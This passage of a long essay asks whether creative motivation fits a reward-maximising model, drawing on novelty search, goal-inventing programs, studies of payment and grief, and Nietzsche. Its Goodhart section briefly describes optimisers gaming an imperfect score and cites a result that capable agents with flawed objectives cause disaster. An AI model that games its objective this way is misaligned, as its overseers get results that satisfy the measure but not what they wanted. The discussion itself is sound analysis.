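| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average and goal-based search about 56,000. In the hard maze, an algorithm that chose its survivors at random succeeded in 4 runs out of 40, and goal-based search did no better. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar result for an even more misleading maze, which novelty search solved in 48 runs out of 100 and goal-based search never solved.

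The experiment without the outer walls shows that novelty search depends on constraints that rule out easy ways of being new. Without the walls, a robot could finish somewhere new just by wandering across the empty space outside, which taught it nothing about mazes. With the walls in place, a robot that ran out of easy places to go had to learn to steer. The songwriter could likewise write new lines by picking words from a dictionary at random. A verse form, a tune and the facts about her brother would rule out most of these lines, and she would soon have to try something more difficult to be new.

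Despite its title, *Abandoning Objectives* describes a form of optimisation. Lehman and Stanley write that their method "explicitly maximizes novelty", and it keeps whichever candidates score highest. It has no fixed target, because each discovery lowers the novelty score of similar behaviours, so no behaviour keeps the highest score. The algorithm still checks each robot against the original goal, but only to find out when to stop.

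The researchers' knowledge of the problem also influenced the search through their choice of d. They compared robots by their final position because they knew the task was to reach a particular place. When they instead compared robots by their final distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

The mazes suggest that a standard that is good for recognising a finished work can be a bad guide towards it. If the songwriter rewrote her song from the point of view of her brother's dog, it would be a worse memorial, but she might find a verse that she could not have reached by hill climbing, which keeps only changes that raise the score.

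Lehman and Stanley observe in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the evolution of art lacks a single fixed goal. That is true, but it doesn't follow that individual artists lack goals. Thousands of painters could each pursue a definite goal without painting as a whole having one.

### Inventing a goal

People also invent new goals, some of them very strange. Junyi Chu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz discuss such goals in "In praise of folly" (2024), including Gareth Wild's attempt to park in every space in a supermarket car park. They argue that even foolish goals are useful because they give people something to test their ideas and plans against, and those ideas may turn out to be useful for something else. Someone with Wild's goal needs a map of the spaces, a record of the ones he has used and a plan for the busy ones, and he could later apply the same skills to other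 goals.

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, studied how people invent goals like these. They asked volunteers to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom and make up a single-player game with a scoring system. This produced 98 usable games, many of which involved throwing balls into a bin or stacking blocks. The researchers translated each game by hand into a short program that specifies what the player has to do and how many points it earns. The program can calculate the score from a record of someone's play, so it works as a reward function that can take earlier events into account.

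The programs let the researchers count how often the games shared the same structures. Of the 126 structures they identified, the five most common made up almost half of all occurrences, while half of the structures appeared only once. People seem to invent goals largely by recombining familiar parts and occasionally adding something of their own. They also used common sense about objects. Many of them stacked blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

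Writing goals as programs makes them easy to recombine. Abel and Ho explain why recombining behaviour would not be enough. If one rat wants a big cheese straight ahead and a small one to the left, and another wants the same big cheese and a small one to the right, averaging their routes gives a straight line to the big cheese that misses both small ones. A rat with the combined goal would collect all three.

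Davidson and colleagues then built a system that generates new games. It scores each game's fitness as a weighted sum of 89 features, such as how long the program is and whether its parts are related. The system learned the weights by comparing the human games with versions that the researchers had randomly altered to damage them. It then searched for games with high scores, keeping the best game it found of each kind instead of only the best overall. Some of the games it kept were "matched", meaning that there was already a human game of the same kind, and others were "unmatched".

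A hundred people rated human, matched and unmatched games on seven five-point scales, without knowing which were which. The human and matched games did not differ significantly on any scale. The unmatched games scored about one point lower than the human games for being understandable and fun to play, and about 1.4 points lower for seeming human. The raters did not have to guess where a game came from. They also often disagreed with each other, which makes small differences hard to detect. The system can clearly produce sensible goals of familiar kinds, but the result does not prove that matched games are as good as human ones.

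Optimisation can therefore generate goals as well as pursue them, but this doesn't settle whether anything wants those goals. The system writes games but never plays them. A person could also write down a hundred challenges without wanting to attempt any of them. Even the human games are weak evidence about wanting, because the participants invented them on request and for payment, although they could play them.

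An engineer could pass one of the programs to a learning agent as its reward. The combined system would then invent a goal and pursue it, which is closer to what Wild did. But it would still need a way to choose which of its 2,000 games to pursue. The fitness score would be a poor guide, because games with higher scores tended to get lower ratings for creativity. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the score favours the most typical games.

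Their method also does not yet cover every goal. They say it is not obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program, and they left out games that required too much interpretation. "Do justice to my brother" would present the same difficulty. A programmer could award a point for every verse that does him justice, but the hard part would still be deciding which verses do.

### Trying to win for the sake of trying

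The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers one explanation of why people take up goals they have no prior reason to care about. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), he distinguishes achievement play, in which someone plays because she values winning, from striving play, in which she takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. A striving player tries hard to win, but she may refuse to read a strategy guide that would make winning easy. When the game is over, she can drop the goal without regret. Nguyen also describes games in which the best part is failing, such as Twister, where falling is funny only if the players were really trying to stay upright.

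In striving play, the player adopts a goal for the sake of pursuing it, which seems to reverse the usual order of means and ends. A utility function over whole histories can still represent her preferences. She might assign 10 to winning after a hard game, 9 to losing after a hard game and 2 to winning without effort. But she can't keep these numbers in mind as she plays, because she might then throw away a winning move to prolong the game, and she would no longer be trying to win. She does better by her own ranking if she cares only about winning while the game lasts.

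This suggests a model with two levels. The player chooses the goal g for which

expected value of the history that results from pursuing g

is highest. Within the game, g is all she optimises for. Such a model captures much of Nguyen's account, provided that she can really put the outer ranking aside and come back to it afterwards.

Some of what the songwriter does is striving play. If she decides to write a verse using only one-syllable words, she probably doesn't value short words for themselves, and she can abandon the rule tomorrow. Her aim of writing truthfully about her brother is different, because she would not be content to spend an absorbing few months on the song and then throw it away, and she would still care about the aim once the work was over.

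### Where intrinsic rewards come from

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto proposed a similar two-level model in "Where Do Rewards Come From?" (2009), in which evolution selects the goals. They separate fitness, which measures how well an animal's life serves reproduction, from the reward that the animal learns to collect. The best reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness when an animal with limited time and ability learns from it. It need not reward the same things that contribute to fitness.

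In one of their experiments, a simulated animal lives with two boxes that contain no food for the first half of its life. Reward functions that also rewarded opening boxes did better than one that rewarded only eating. Suppose a life lasts 100 days, food appears after day 50, and learning to open a box takes 20 days. An animal that likes opening boxes will have learned by day 50 and can eat on all 50 remaining days. An animal rewarded only by food has no reason to practise before then, so it eats on at most 30. Natural selection would favour the first animal, even though it gets no food from the boxes it opens in the first 50 days.

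This explains how an animal could come to do something for its own sake. Opening boxes is a final end for the animal, although its liking for it exists because it once led to food. The animal knows nothing about a shortage, so it isn't playing to prepare for one. Schmidhuber gives a similar reason for building curiosity into machines from the start, which is that external rewards may be too rare for an agent to discover that curiosity helps it get them. Human curiosity may have evolved for such reasons, but the box example shows only that this is possible.

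In *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton argue that an agent's goals are its own only if they arise from its need to maintain itself, as a living thing's do. They imagine asking The Painting Fool, a portrait-painting program, why it painted someone in a certain way. A truthful answer would be that it had read a newspaper article, which set its simulated mood. It read the article because its programmer told it to, and the programmer did so to make it seem more creative, so the explanation ends with the programmer's purposes. Giving the program an intrinsic reward for novelty would not obviously make its goals its own, because the programmer would have chosen that reward too.

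Their condition seems too narrow for the songwriter, who is neglecting paid work to write a song that won't help her survive. She didn't choose to be curious, either. If evolution could give her a motive that is still her own, then an outside origin can't by itself disqualify a motive. Guckelsberger and colleagues could reply that she is at least a being for whom things can go well or badly, but that is a separate requirement, and perhaps a better one.

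### When the score takes over

Any score for interest, novelty or fun stands in for something harder to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Evolutionary algorithms provide many examples. Lehman et al., in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare the algorithms to a genie who satisfies the letter of a request in a way nobody anticipated.

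Searching harder can make the problem worse. Suppose a program scores song drafts for interest, and its scores are roughly right except that it gives the top score to the one draft in a thousand made of rare words in random order. Someone who writes five drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one has about a 0.5 per cent chance of keeping nonsense. A program that generates 10,000 drafts will almost certainly choose nonsense. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a much more general result of this type in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with an imperfect objective produces disastrous results, while random behaviour is harmless and an agent of suitably limited ability does some good.

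The unmatched games may be a mild case of the same problem. The system gave many of them high fitness scores, but people found them less fun and less human-like than games people had invented. Some of the difference remained after the researchers took fitness into account. The score was learned from human games, and it was less reliable for kinds of game that no human had supplied.

Compression progress resists some forms of gaming. If the reward is the old number of bits minus the new, forgetting a tune and relearning it would yield no net reward, because forgetting would give −180 and relearning would give 180. An agent that fed itself an endless supply of easy puzzles would gradually learn how they work, and each new one would save fewer bits than the last, much as people tire of sudoku. But a large enough variety of trivial puzzles could keep it busy for a very long time, and the reward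 has no penalty for wasting time this way.

People can also defend themselves by noticing when a score has gone wrong. If the songwriter sets herself a target of 300 words a day and starts padding her verses, she can see that the target is no longer helping. Nguyen worries that people sometimes lose this ability. He uses the term "value capture" for cases where someone's rich and subtle values give way to simplified versions, often numerical ones that an institution supplies. His examples include people who start exercising for their health and end up caring about the step count on a fitness tracker.

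Value capture differs from Goodhart's law. If a songwriter pads her verses to reach 300 words and regrets it, that is Goodhart's law. Her measure has failed, but she still wants a good song. Under value capture, she regards the padded verses as a success. Nguyen contrasts this with games, where a simple score does little harm because the player can put it aside at the end. In the two-level model, value capture means that the inner goal has replaced the outer ranking that was the reason for adopting it. A utility function would fit the songwriter's choices both before and after this change, so to call the change a loss, we also need a view about which values were worth keeping.

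### Interest in this task and no other

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, object that the intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning is only "approximate" and "synthetic". This motivation gives an agent an incentive to seek solutions with useful features, such as covering unexplored parts of the problem. By intrinsic motivation, psychologists of creativity mean an interest in the task itself, which may include choosing a different task or reframing the current one to make it more enjoyable.

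The objection holds for agents rewarded for novelty or learning in general. Such an agent will drop a song that would have saved it 180 bits for a bus timetable that will save it 200. The songwriter would not make that exchange, however interesting the timetable was. But this may be a fault of these particular rewards, because an agent's curiosity can be directed at something more specific.

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) is about the desire for one particular piece of information. If a novel mentions a splash of dark fluid on a white wall, a reader may want to know how it got there. She can't describe the answer, but she knows it must involve the fluid and the wall, which is enough to guide her search. Finding out something else, however surprising, won't satisfy her. The songwriter's question about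 what her brother was like could guide her in the same way before she has any idea of the answer.

Ady and colleagues built a simple agent to show that a reward learner can behave like this. The agent moved around a grid in which certain places made it curious about a target elsewhere. It headed for the target, lost interest on arrival, and gradually came to prefer the places that had made it curious. Similarly, a reader who has finished a book goes back to the bookshop for another one.

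This partly answers Franceschelli and Musolesi's objection, since the agent pursues one thing and will not accept a substitute. But its designers still decided what would make it curious. Specific curiosity also ends once the question is answered, whereas the songwriter could learn everything she wanted to know about her brother from his diary and still want to finish the song.

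## What do studies show about payment, suffering and creative work?

The songwriter turned down better-paid work to write about her brother, and she would refuse a drug that dulled her grief. Both decisions make sense if payment harms creative work and suffering improves it. Psychologists and economists have tested both ideas, with mixed results.

People also cite these results when arguing about whether creative people maximise a reward. In these arguments, it is easy to confuse reward in the reinforcement-learning sense with an external incentive, which is something other people offer, such as a fee, a prize or praise. An agent's reward may depend on a fee a great deal, slightly or not at all. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) describes how behaviourists, who explained behaviour by external reinforcement, could not account for play and exploration, which seemed to need none. Later psychologists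 thought these activities were reinforcing in themselves, so they still explained behaviour by reward, but no longer by external incentives alone.

### How payment can spoil a maximiser's work

Suppose the songwriter can write either two truthful lines in a morning or ten padded ones. A truthful line is worth 5 to her and a padded line is worth nothing. A publisher might pay her 2 for every line, or 2 for every truthful line:

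| Payment | Value of two truthful lines | Value of ten padded lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| 2 for every line | 14 | 20 |
| 2 for every truthful line | 14 | 0 |

A songwriter will pad a song if the publisher pays for every line, but not if he pays only for truthful lines. She picks the higher total each time, so she is a maximiser even when payment makes the song worse. An experiment in which payment harms creative work may therefore show only that the experimenters paid for the wrong thing. It would be evidence against the theory that people care only about payment, but few people believe that theory.

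### Certificates, reasons and commissions

In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published an experiment with 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later they put the pens out again without offering certificates. The children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who had received nothing and 18 per cent for those who had been surprised. Judges also rated the drawings made for a promised certificate as worse than the others.

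The songwriter's table can't explain this result. It treats payment as an addition to a fixed value, so drawing should have been worth as much to the children after the certificates as before. Disappointment that the certificates had stopped is not enough to explain it either, because the children given a surprise certificate also received no more. Only the other group had been promised a certificate before drawing. Lepper and his colleagues thought that children who draw for a promised certificate come to see drawing as something they do for certificates. A reward model can allow for this by letting a child revise her estimate of how enjoyable drawing is. It would then need a theory of how children interpret promises, and that theory would provide most of the explanation.

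Amabile (1985), in *Motivation and Creativity*, found a related effect in young adults without offering them any reward. She asked 72 people actively involved in creative writing to write two short poems. Before the second poem, one group filled in a questionnaire about intrinsic reasons for writing, such as enjoying self-expression. Another group filled in one about extrinsic reasons, such as impressing a teacher, and a third group filled in neither. Amabile reports that the poems written after the extrinsic questionnaire were significantly less creative than those of either other group.

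These writers already had their own reasons for writing, and a few minutes with a questionnaire can hardly have replaced those reasons. The effect probably came from what they were thinking about as they wrote. If so, a songwriter might write a worse verse on a morning when she is thinking about reviews, even if she cares no more about them than the day before. But the experiment involved two very short poems in a single session, so it is weak evidence about how years of worrying about reviews would affect her.

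Amabile and two colleagues later studied 23 professional artists, each of whom supplied ten commissioned works and ten uncommissioned ones. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the commissioned works as less creative, though no worse technically. This study is more realistic than having people write poems in a laboratory, but it can't isolate the effect of money, because clients often also choose the subject, size and deadline, and artists choose which commissions to accept. An agency that wanted a cheerful thirty-second song about a car would limit the songwriter's options even if she worked for free.

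### When incentives help

Robert Eisenberger argued that incentives can increase creativity if people know they are being rewarded for creativity. In 1998 he, Stephen Armeli and Jean Pretz published two experiments with 436 schoolchildren. Promising a reward made the children's drawings more creative if the instructions made clear that the task called for creativity, or if the children had earlier practised thinking of unusual uses for objects. Without such a hint, a child might suppose that the adult wanted a neat drawing.

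Kristin Byron and Shalini Khazanchi's 2012 meta-analysis of 60 studies largely supports Eisenberger. Incentives for being creative tended to increase creativity, and they worked better when people received useful feedback and had more choice about how to do the task. Incentives for finishing a task, or for performing well in general, slightly reduced creativity. We would expect this pattern from the songwriter's table, since people do more of what they are paid for.

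Paying for creativity requires someone who can recognise it, which is easier with a child's drawing than with a song when the standard for judging it is still changing. A patron could promise the songwriter a bonus for a truthful song, but he would have to judge the result, and she might start writing to fit his idea of truth.

Researchers disagree more about how incentives affect people's interest in a task. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reported that incentives reduce interest in a wide range of cases. Others replied that this happens only when people already enjoy the task and the incentive is tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to performance. Even this narrower claim applies to the nursery-school children, and it could apply to a songwriter on a flat fee.

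People who are interested in a task seem to do it better. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014) combined data on more than 212,000 people at school, at work and in physical activities, and found correlations of 0.21 to 0.45 between intrinsic motivation and performance. But most of that performance was not creative. Grant and Berry (2012) describe the evidence on creativity as mixed, because some studies found a clear association with intrinsic motivation and others found a weak one or none. Their own research suggests that the association is stronger among people who also want to benefit others.

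Most experiments on incentives are also very short. *The Role of Incentives in Sustaining High-Creativity Production Over Time* points out that a single laboratory session can't capture the "defocused attention" that some researchers consider essential to staying creative for long. The songwriter may work out the second verse on a walk three weeks after getting stuck, and an incentive might affect whether she takes that walk. The evidence so far gives her some reason to be wary of a client who wants a particular kind of song, but much less reason to refuse a grant that lets her choose what to write.

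### Rejection and mood in the laboratory

*The Dark Side of Creativity* (Akinola and Mendes, 2008) describes an experiment that deliberately upset some of its participants. The 96 participants, aged 18 to 25, took part in a mock job interview. Some gave a speech to two interviewers who frowned, shook their heads and told them to be clearer. Others spoke to interviewers who smiled and praised them, and a third group spoke alone. Everyone then had ten minutes to make a collage out of felt, paper, glue and glitter. Eight artists rated each collage by marking 18-millimetre lines that ran from low to high. The collages scored an average of 9.4 after rejection, 8.4 after speaking alone and 7.7 after praise. The scores after rejection were significantly higher than those of both other groups.

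Akinola and Mendes also measured DHEAS, a hormone that tends to be low in people being treated for depression. Among the rejected participants, those with less DHEAS reported stronger negative feelings and made more creative collages, and the feelings statistically accounted for part of the effect. But the experimenters randomly assigned only the rejection, so the feelings may not have caused the improvement. Akinola and Mendes mention that rejection might instead have made people try harder, while praise might have left them thinking they had already done enough. If so, grief would help the songwriter, who already compares forty versions of a line, only by making her work even harder.

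Other experiments give less support to the idea that feeling bad helps creativity. A 2008 meta-analysis by Matthijs Baas, Carsten De Dreu and Bernard Nijstad combined 102 results on mood and creativity. People were slightly more creative in positive moods than in neutral ones, with a correlation of 0.15, or about 2 per cent of the variation in creativity. Negative moods made no significant difference, with a correlation of −0.03. Sadness had no reliable effect. Fear and anxiety went with lower creativity, especially when researchers measured how easily people switched between different kinds of idea.

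The same three psychologists argue in *Hedonic tone and activation level in the mood creativity link* that it also matters how activating a mood is. From four studies, they conclude that activating moods such as anger and joy lead to more ideas, and more original ones, than sadness or relaxation do. Joy helps by making people more flexible, and anger by making them more persistent. This could explain the collages, since a hostile interview is presumably more activating than saddening. It would also mean that the songwriter's mood on the night she shouted over two chords was better for having ideas than her quiet sadness in the following months, although she got only one line from that night.

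Moods in these experiments usually last only minutes, so they are a poor guide to bereavement. An experiment that puts each person in one mood would also miss any benefit of moving between moods. Some psychologists propose that new ideas come when negative feelings give way to strongly positive ones. That pattern might describe the songwriter's terrible night, followed by months of calm revision, better than either mood alone would.

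### Composers in mourning

*How Are You, My Dearest Mozart?* (Borowiecki, 2017) used unexpected deaths in the families of Mozart, Beethoven and Liszt as the nearest substitute for an experiment, since researchers cannot assign bereavement at random. A computer program calculated the percentage of negative words, such as "grief" and "hurt", in English translations of 1,432 of the composers' letters. This percentage was each letter's index of negative emotion. Borowiecki measured creativity by the number of important works, as selected by a reference book, that the composer wrote in the year of the letter.

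The method, known as instrumental variables, uses only the changes in mood that the deaths account for. In the year after a death, the index rose by about 0.87, from an average of roughly 1.1. Borowiecki's estimates imply that the composers also wrote about 2.2 more important works. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of negative emotion:

2.2 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.5 works for each point on the index

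This is a large effect, but the margin of error runs from about 0.5 to 4.5 works. When Borowiecki set the deaths aside and compared letters with more and fewer negative words, taking account of the composer's age and circumstances, output differed by only 0.06 works per point, which could easily be chance. He suggests that finishing a good piece may have cheered the composers up, which would hide the benefit of their earlier misery.

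Borowiecki's larger estimate is correct only if a death affects output solely through negative emotion. He checked whether money could explain the result. It held when he left out the deaths of fathers, who were usually the main earners, and the composers did not write more about money after a death. But a death could also change a composer's duties, company or sense of how long he had left. The songwriter might work harder after a funeral because it reminds her that she will die too, regardless of how sad she is.

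Borowiecki also concludes that sadness matters more than anger or anxiety. He estimated the effect of each emotion separately:

| Emotion | Rise after a death | Estimated works per point | Rise × works per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.155 | 14.18 | 2.2 |
| Anger | 0.180 | 12.22 | 2.2 |
| Sadness | 0.299 | 7.33 | 2.2 |

Each calculation attributes the same 2.2 extra works to a different emotion. Sadness has the strongest statistical support because its estimate is slightly more precise, with a p-value of 0.052 compared with 0.1 to 0.12 for the others. A death makes people sad, angry and anxious at once, so this method can't show which feeling, if any, produced the music.

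There were also only twelve deaths. Half were in Mozart's family, and only one was of a sibling, Beethoven's brother, in 1815. All the letters a composer wrote in one year share the same output figure, so the 1,432 letters provide far fewer than 1,432 independent observations of creativity. *Mozart's Emotions and Creativity* (2022) presents an exercise in which readers can reproduce the main findings, which is a useful check on the calculations but uses the same three composers.

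### Painters in mourning

Graddy and Lieberman (2018) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about painters in *Death, Bereavement, and Creativity*. They collected the death dates of relatives and friends of 33 French and 15 American artists, along with more than 12,000 prices for the artists' paintings. According to *Tortured artists torture their wallet* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, paintings from the year after a death sold for about 35 per cent less than the artist's other work and were less likely to be in the collections of five major museums. The effect did not differ significantly between the deaths of parents, siblings and friends, and prices usually recovered after a year.

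The size of the drop is uncertain. Smithsonian Magazine's *Grief May Not Make Artists Better* gives an earlier estimate of 52 per cent, but the abstract of the final paper reports only "some evidence" of lower prices. The sales took place between 1972 and 2014, long after most of the French artists had died, so the prices reflect what later buyers would pay. Buyers may prefer cheerful subjects or large canvases, and a grieving painter might produce fewer of either without being less creative. Museum purchases probably don't explain the low prices. If museums had taken the best paintings off the market, they would have taken fewer from the year after a death, so the paintings from that year that were still for sale should have been more valuable.

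Both findings could be true, since Borowiecki counted successes and Graddy and Lieberman mostly compared averages. Suppose an artist normally makes ten works a year, three of them important, but makes twenty in the year after a death, four of them important. The number of important works rises, but the proportion falls from 30 to 20 per cent. A death may also affect music and painting differently, or one of the findings may be wrong.

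Grief can also stop a work altogether. Graddy and Lieberman mention that Édouard Manet began *The Funeral* after his friend Charles Baudelaire died in 1867 and never finished it. An unfinished painting leaves some evidence, but a song that someone was too unhappy to begin doesn't appear in any data.

Early losses may affect creative work differently from recent ones. In Pacific Standard's *Contrary to Cliché, Misery May Inhibit Creativity*, Graddy and Lieberman accept that people regarded as geniuses were more likely than others to have lost a parent when young. Their study looked mainly at the first year of adult grief, whereas an artist who was orphaned at eight has had decades to draw on the loss in their work.

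### Illness, occupation and fame

Older studies reported very high rates of mental illness among artists. Akinola and Mendes cite Kay Redfield Jamison's estimate that mood disorders are eight to ten times more common in writers and artists than in the general population. Such figures tend to come from small groups of eminent people or from biographies, and biographers have an incentive to write about dramatic lives.

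Biographers' choice of subjects could make torment seem more common among great artists than it is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 artists are tormented and 900 are content, and that a tenth of each group does excellent work, so torment makes no difference to quality. If biographers write about all ten excellent tormented artists but only half of the 90 excellent contented ones, ten of the 55 biographies will be about tormented artists. Readers would find torment in 18 per cent of the great artists they read about, although only 10 per cent of all great artists were tormented.

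Simon Kyaga and colleagues avoided this problem by using Swedish population registers. In a study published in 2013, they compared how often about 1.2 million psychiatric patients and similar people with no diagnosis had creative occupations, which included scientific as well as artistic ones. For most disorders, patients were no more likely than the comparison group to have such an occupation, but people with bipolar disorder were about 8 per cent more likely. Authors, however, had higher rates of suicide and of several disorders, including schizophrenia, depression and anxiety.

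The registers record people's occupations and diagnoses, but not how good their work was or why they did it. Borowiecki objects that Kyaga and colleagues did not consider whether illness influences occupation or the other way round. Illness might give people something to write about, or it might prevent them from working regular office hours, leaving writing as one of the few jobs they can do. Writing alone for years on an uncertain income could also make people ill.

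Kyaga and colleagues found that creative occupations were more common among close relatives of people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, even when the relatives had no diagnosis themselves. This suggests that something in the genes or upbringing of these families contributes to both creativity and illness. If so, someone could have the creative advantage without the illness. The finding doesn't show that the relatives led easy lives, since having a brother with schizophrenia can be very hard.

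The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton suggests that creative people typically have better mental health than others, but that the most creative among them are at greater risk of mental illness. This would reconcile the gloomy biographies with the milder findings from the registers. Fame might also explain part of the higher risk, because famous people face public criticism and their admirers take more interest in their breakdowns.

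### Cause, material, cost or companion

Suffering sometimes seems to cause creative work, but not reliably. The collages are the best evidence because researchers chose at random whom to reject, though the benefit may have come from extra effort. There is little reason to think that sadness in general makes people more creative, or that the songwriter would write better if she were more unhappy.

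It is more plausible that suffering provides material. The psychiatrist Nancy Andreasen thinks that negative emotions can give creative people fertile material. The songwriter draws on her brother's last week in hospital, and she could not have written the same song without it. She doesn't have to be in pain as she works, and she might use the memory better once the pain has eased. Counts of important works and auction prices can't test the idea, because a composer may write a comic opera while grieving or a requiem while content. Researchers would have to compare works about a loss with other works by the same artist from the same period.

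For many people, suffering mainly hinders creative work. The painters Graddy and Lieberman studied seem to have done less valuable work while they were grieving, and writers who are depressed or anxious may lose months of work. Suffering and creative work can also occur together because something else leads to both. Borowiecki describes an example in The Conversation's *Beethoven 250*. Composers who worked in Vienna, Paris and London were much more productive than others, but they were also surprisingly often unhappy or unwell. The competition and company in a big city might explain both, in which case making a composer in a quiet town unhappy would not help his music.

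None of these roles makes suffering a motive. The participants who made collages did not choose to have a hostile interview, and Mozart presumably did not want his children to die. If the songwriter refuses the drug because she thinks grief will make the song better, the evidence only weakly supports her belief. But she may refuse because she wants to understand what she feels, or because dulling her grief would seem disloyal. She would still have those reasons if she learned that contented people write equally good songs.

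Of these studies, Amabile's study of poets comes closest to an experiment on motive. Amabile changed the reasons for writing that the poets had in mind, and this changed what they wrote, although nobody paid them. A model that included only the fee and the finished poem would omit those reasons, which were the only thing Amabile varied.

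## Can a reward account describe someone who seeks hardship?

The songwriter could read the research on grief and creativity, conclude that her sadness wasn't helping the song, and still refuse the drug. A model that treats suffering as negative reward can account for her choice of painful work, because people often accept pain for something better, as they do at the dentist. But most people at the dentist also accept an anaesthetic. If pain only lowers the songwriter's reward, she should take the drug once she is sure it won't harm the song.

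Nietzsche thought people look for suffering because they want something they can't have without it, and he denied that they try to avoid suffering as such.

### Wanting something to overcome

Nietzsche called this motive the will to power. Reginster (2007), in *Nietzsche's New Happiness*, argues that it is a desire to overcome resistance, though many readers have taken it to be a desire to dominate other people. On Reginster's reading, someone with a will to power would be disappointed to meet no opposition, whereas a tyrant would be pleased if everyone obeyed at once.

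Schopenhauer argued that people suffer while they want something and are bored once they have it, because they also have a desire to desire things. Reginster objects that prisoners badly want to be free but still get bored, because they can't do anything about it. People also get bored when they have plenty to do but all of it is easy. Boredom therefore seems to come from a frustrated desire for challenging activity, which Reginster thinks is what Nietzsche meant by the will to power.

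To satisfy this desire, a person must want something else, meet resistance, and overcome it. The songwriter has to want a truthful verse, find it hard to write, and write it. Nietzsche followed Schopenhauer in thinking of suffering as the experience of resistance to what one wants, so anyone who wants resistance wants some suffering too. But the songwriter doesn't want to be stuck forever. Reginster (2004), in *Happiness as a Faustian bargain*, quotes Goethe's Faust, who asks the devil for a game that nobody can win, which would offer plenty of resistance but no way to overcome it.

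Success also ends the satisfaction. Once the songwriter has got the second verse right, it offers no more resistance, and writing it out again would not bring the satisfaction back. She needs a harder verse or another song. Reginster concludes that people can be dissatisfied with an achievement even when nothing is wrong with it, and that Nietzsche's "new happiness" lies in overcoming resistance rather than in contentment.

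A reward function can represent all of this. Suppose the songwriter's reward for overcoming a difficulty is the size of the difficulty multiplied by how much she wants the result for other reasons. If a verse has a difficulty of 3 and she wants it to degree 4, getting it right earns her 12. Copying the verse out isn't difficult, so it earns nothing. Walking around with stones in her shoes is difficult, but she has no other reason to want it, so it earns nothing either. An agent that maximised this reward would never reach a state it wanted to stay in. The same is true of an agent rewarded for compression progress, so an agent's restlessness is not evidence that it isn't maximising a reward.

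Krch (2014), in *Nietzsche's Account of Human Excellence*, accepts Reginster's account of power but finds the argument for it weak. Reginster relies heavily on a note in which Nietzsche argues that living things can't be aiming at pleasure, because all their activity meets resistance and resistance is unpleasant. Krch points out that Epicurus had already answered that people accept pain when they expect it to bring a greater pleasure. And even if every action involves overcoming resistance, people may overcome it only to get what they originally wanted. The songwriter who struggles to find a rhyme might be delighted if the right one came to her immediately.

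Krch also discusses Ivan Soll's objection that power normally means a capacity, which someone can have without using. If Nietzsche meant power in this sense, the songwriter could be content knowing she could write a difficult verse, and would not need to write one.

### Drives and their occasions

Krch thinks the will to power is a tendency in each of a person's drives rather than a separate desire, and Paul Katsafanas holds a similar view. In Nietzsche's psychology, a drive is a lasting disposition towards some kind of activity. Katsafanas (2013) argues in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology* that drives work by affecting what a person feels and notices, and that they are neither little agents inside her nor blind urges. In one of Nietzsche's examples, a stranger laughs at you in the marketplace. Depending on which of your drives is active, you may get angry, hardly notice, or start wondering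 what laughter is.

A drive has an aim, which is its characteristic activity, and an object, which is whatever provides an occasion for that activity. According to Katsafanas, drives dispose people to seek the aim rather than the object. If the songwriter has a drive to write songs, its aim is songwriting, and the song about her brother is its present object. This would explain why finishing one song leads her to begin another.

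In *Fugitive Pleasure and the Meaningful Life* (2015), Katsafanas adds that everything people do out of a drive aims partly at overcoming resistance, but he thinks they also need to see a point in overcoming it. For example, nobody is tempted to slam their hand in a car door, even though that would give them plenty to overcome. Nietzsche wrote in *On the Genealogy of Morality* that people will even seek out suffering if someone shows them a meaning for it. Katsafanas concludes that people need demanding values, which they don't simply weigh against comfort. Someone with only ordinary preferences can switch on the television whenever a subject gets difficult.

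The claim that all action aims at overcoming resistance is hard to believe. *The Nietzschean Self*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by Katsafanas, calls it "rather incredible". *Normativity and the Will to Power* raises the wider question of whether actions have any built-in aim. A person who runs a hot bath, for example, seems to want less resistance for an hour, and an ordinary desire for warmth explains her action.

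The distinction between aim and object raises a different problem in the songwriter's case. If her drive aims at songwriting and her brother is only an occasion for it, another subject that was equally hard to write about should do as well, but she would say it wouldn't. Katsafanas could reply that drives make their objects look special. Schopenhauer thought that a man in love believes one particular woman will make him happier than any other could, while the drive that moves him aims only at reproduction. The songwriter's devotion to this song may be a similar effect. But this reply makes the theory hard to test, because indifference to the subject would support it and devotion would not count against it.

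Neither reading explains why she refuses the drug. She faces two obstacles, the difficulty of writing the verse and her brother's death. She can overcome the first but not the second, which causes most of her pain. Nietzsche himself distinguished displeasure that spurs people on from the displeasure of exhaustion, and grief is often exhausting. If she only wanted a difficulty to overcome, she could take the drug and still have the verse to write.

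### Why people climb mountains

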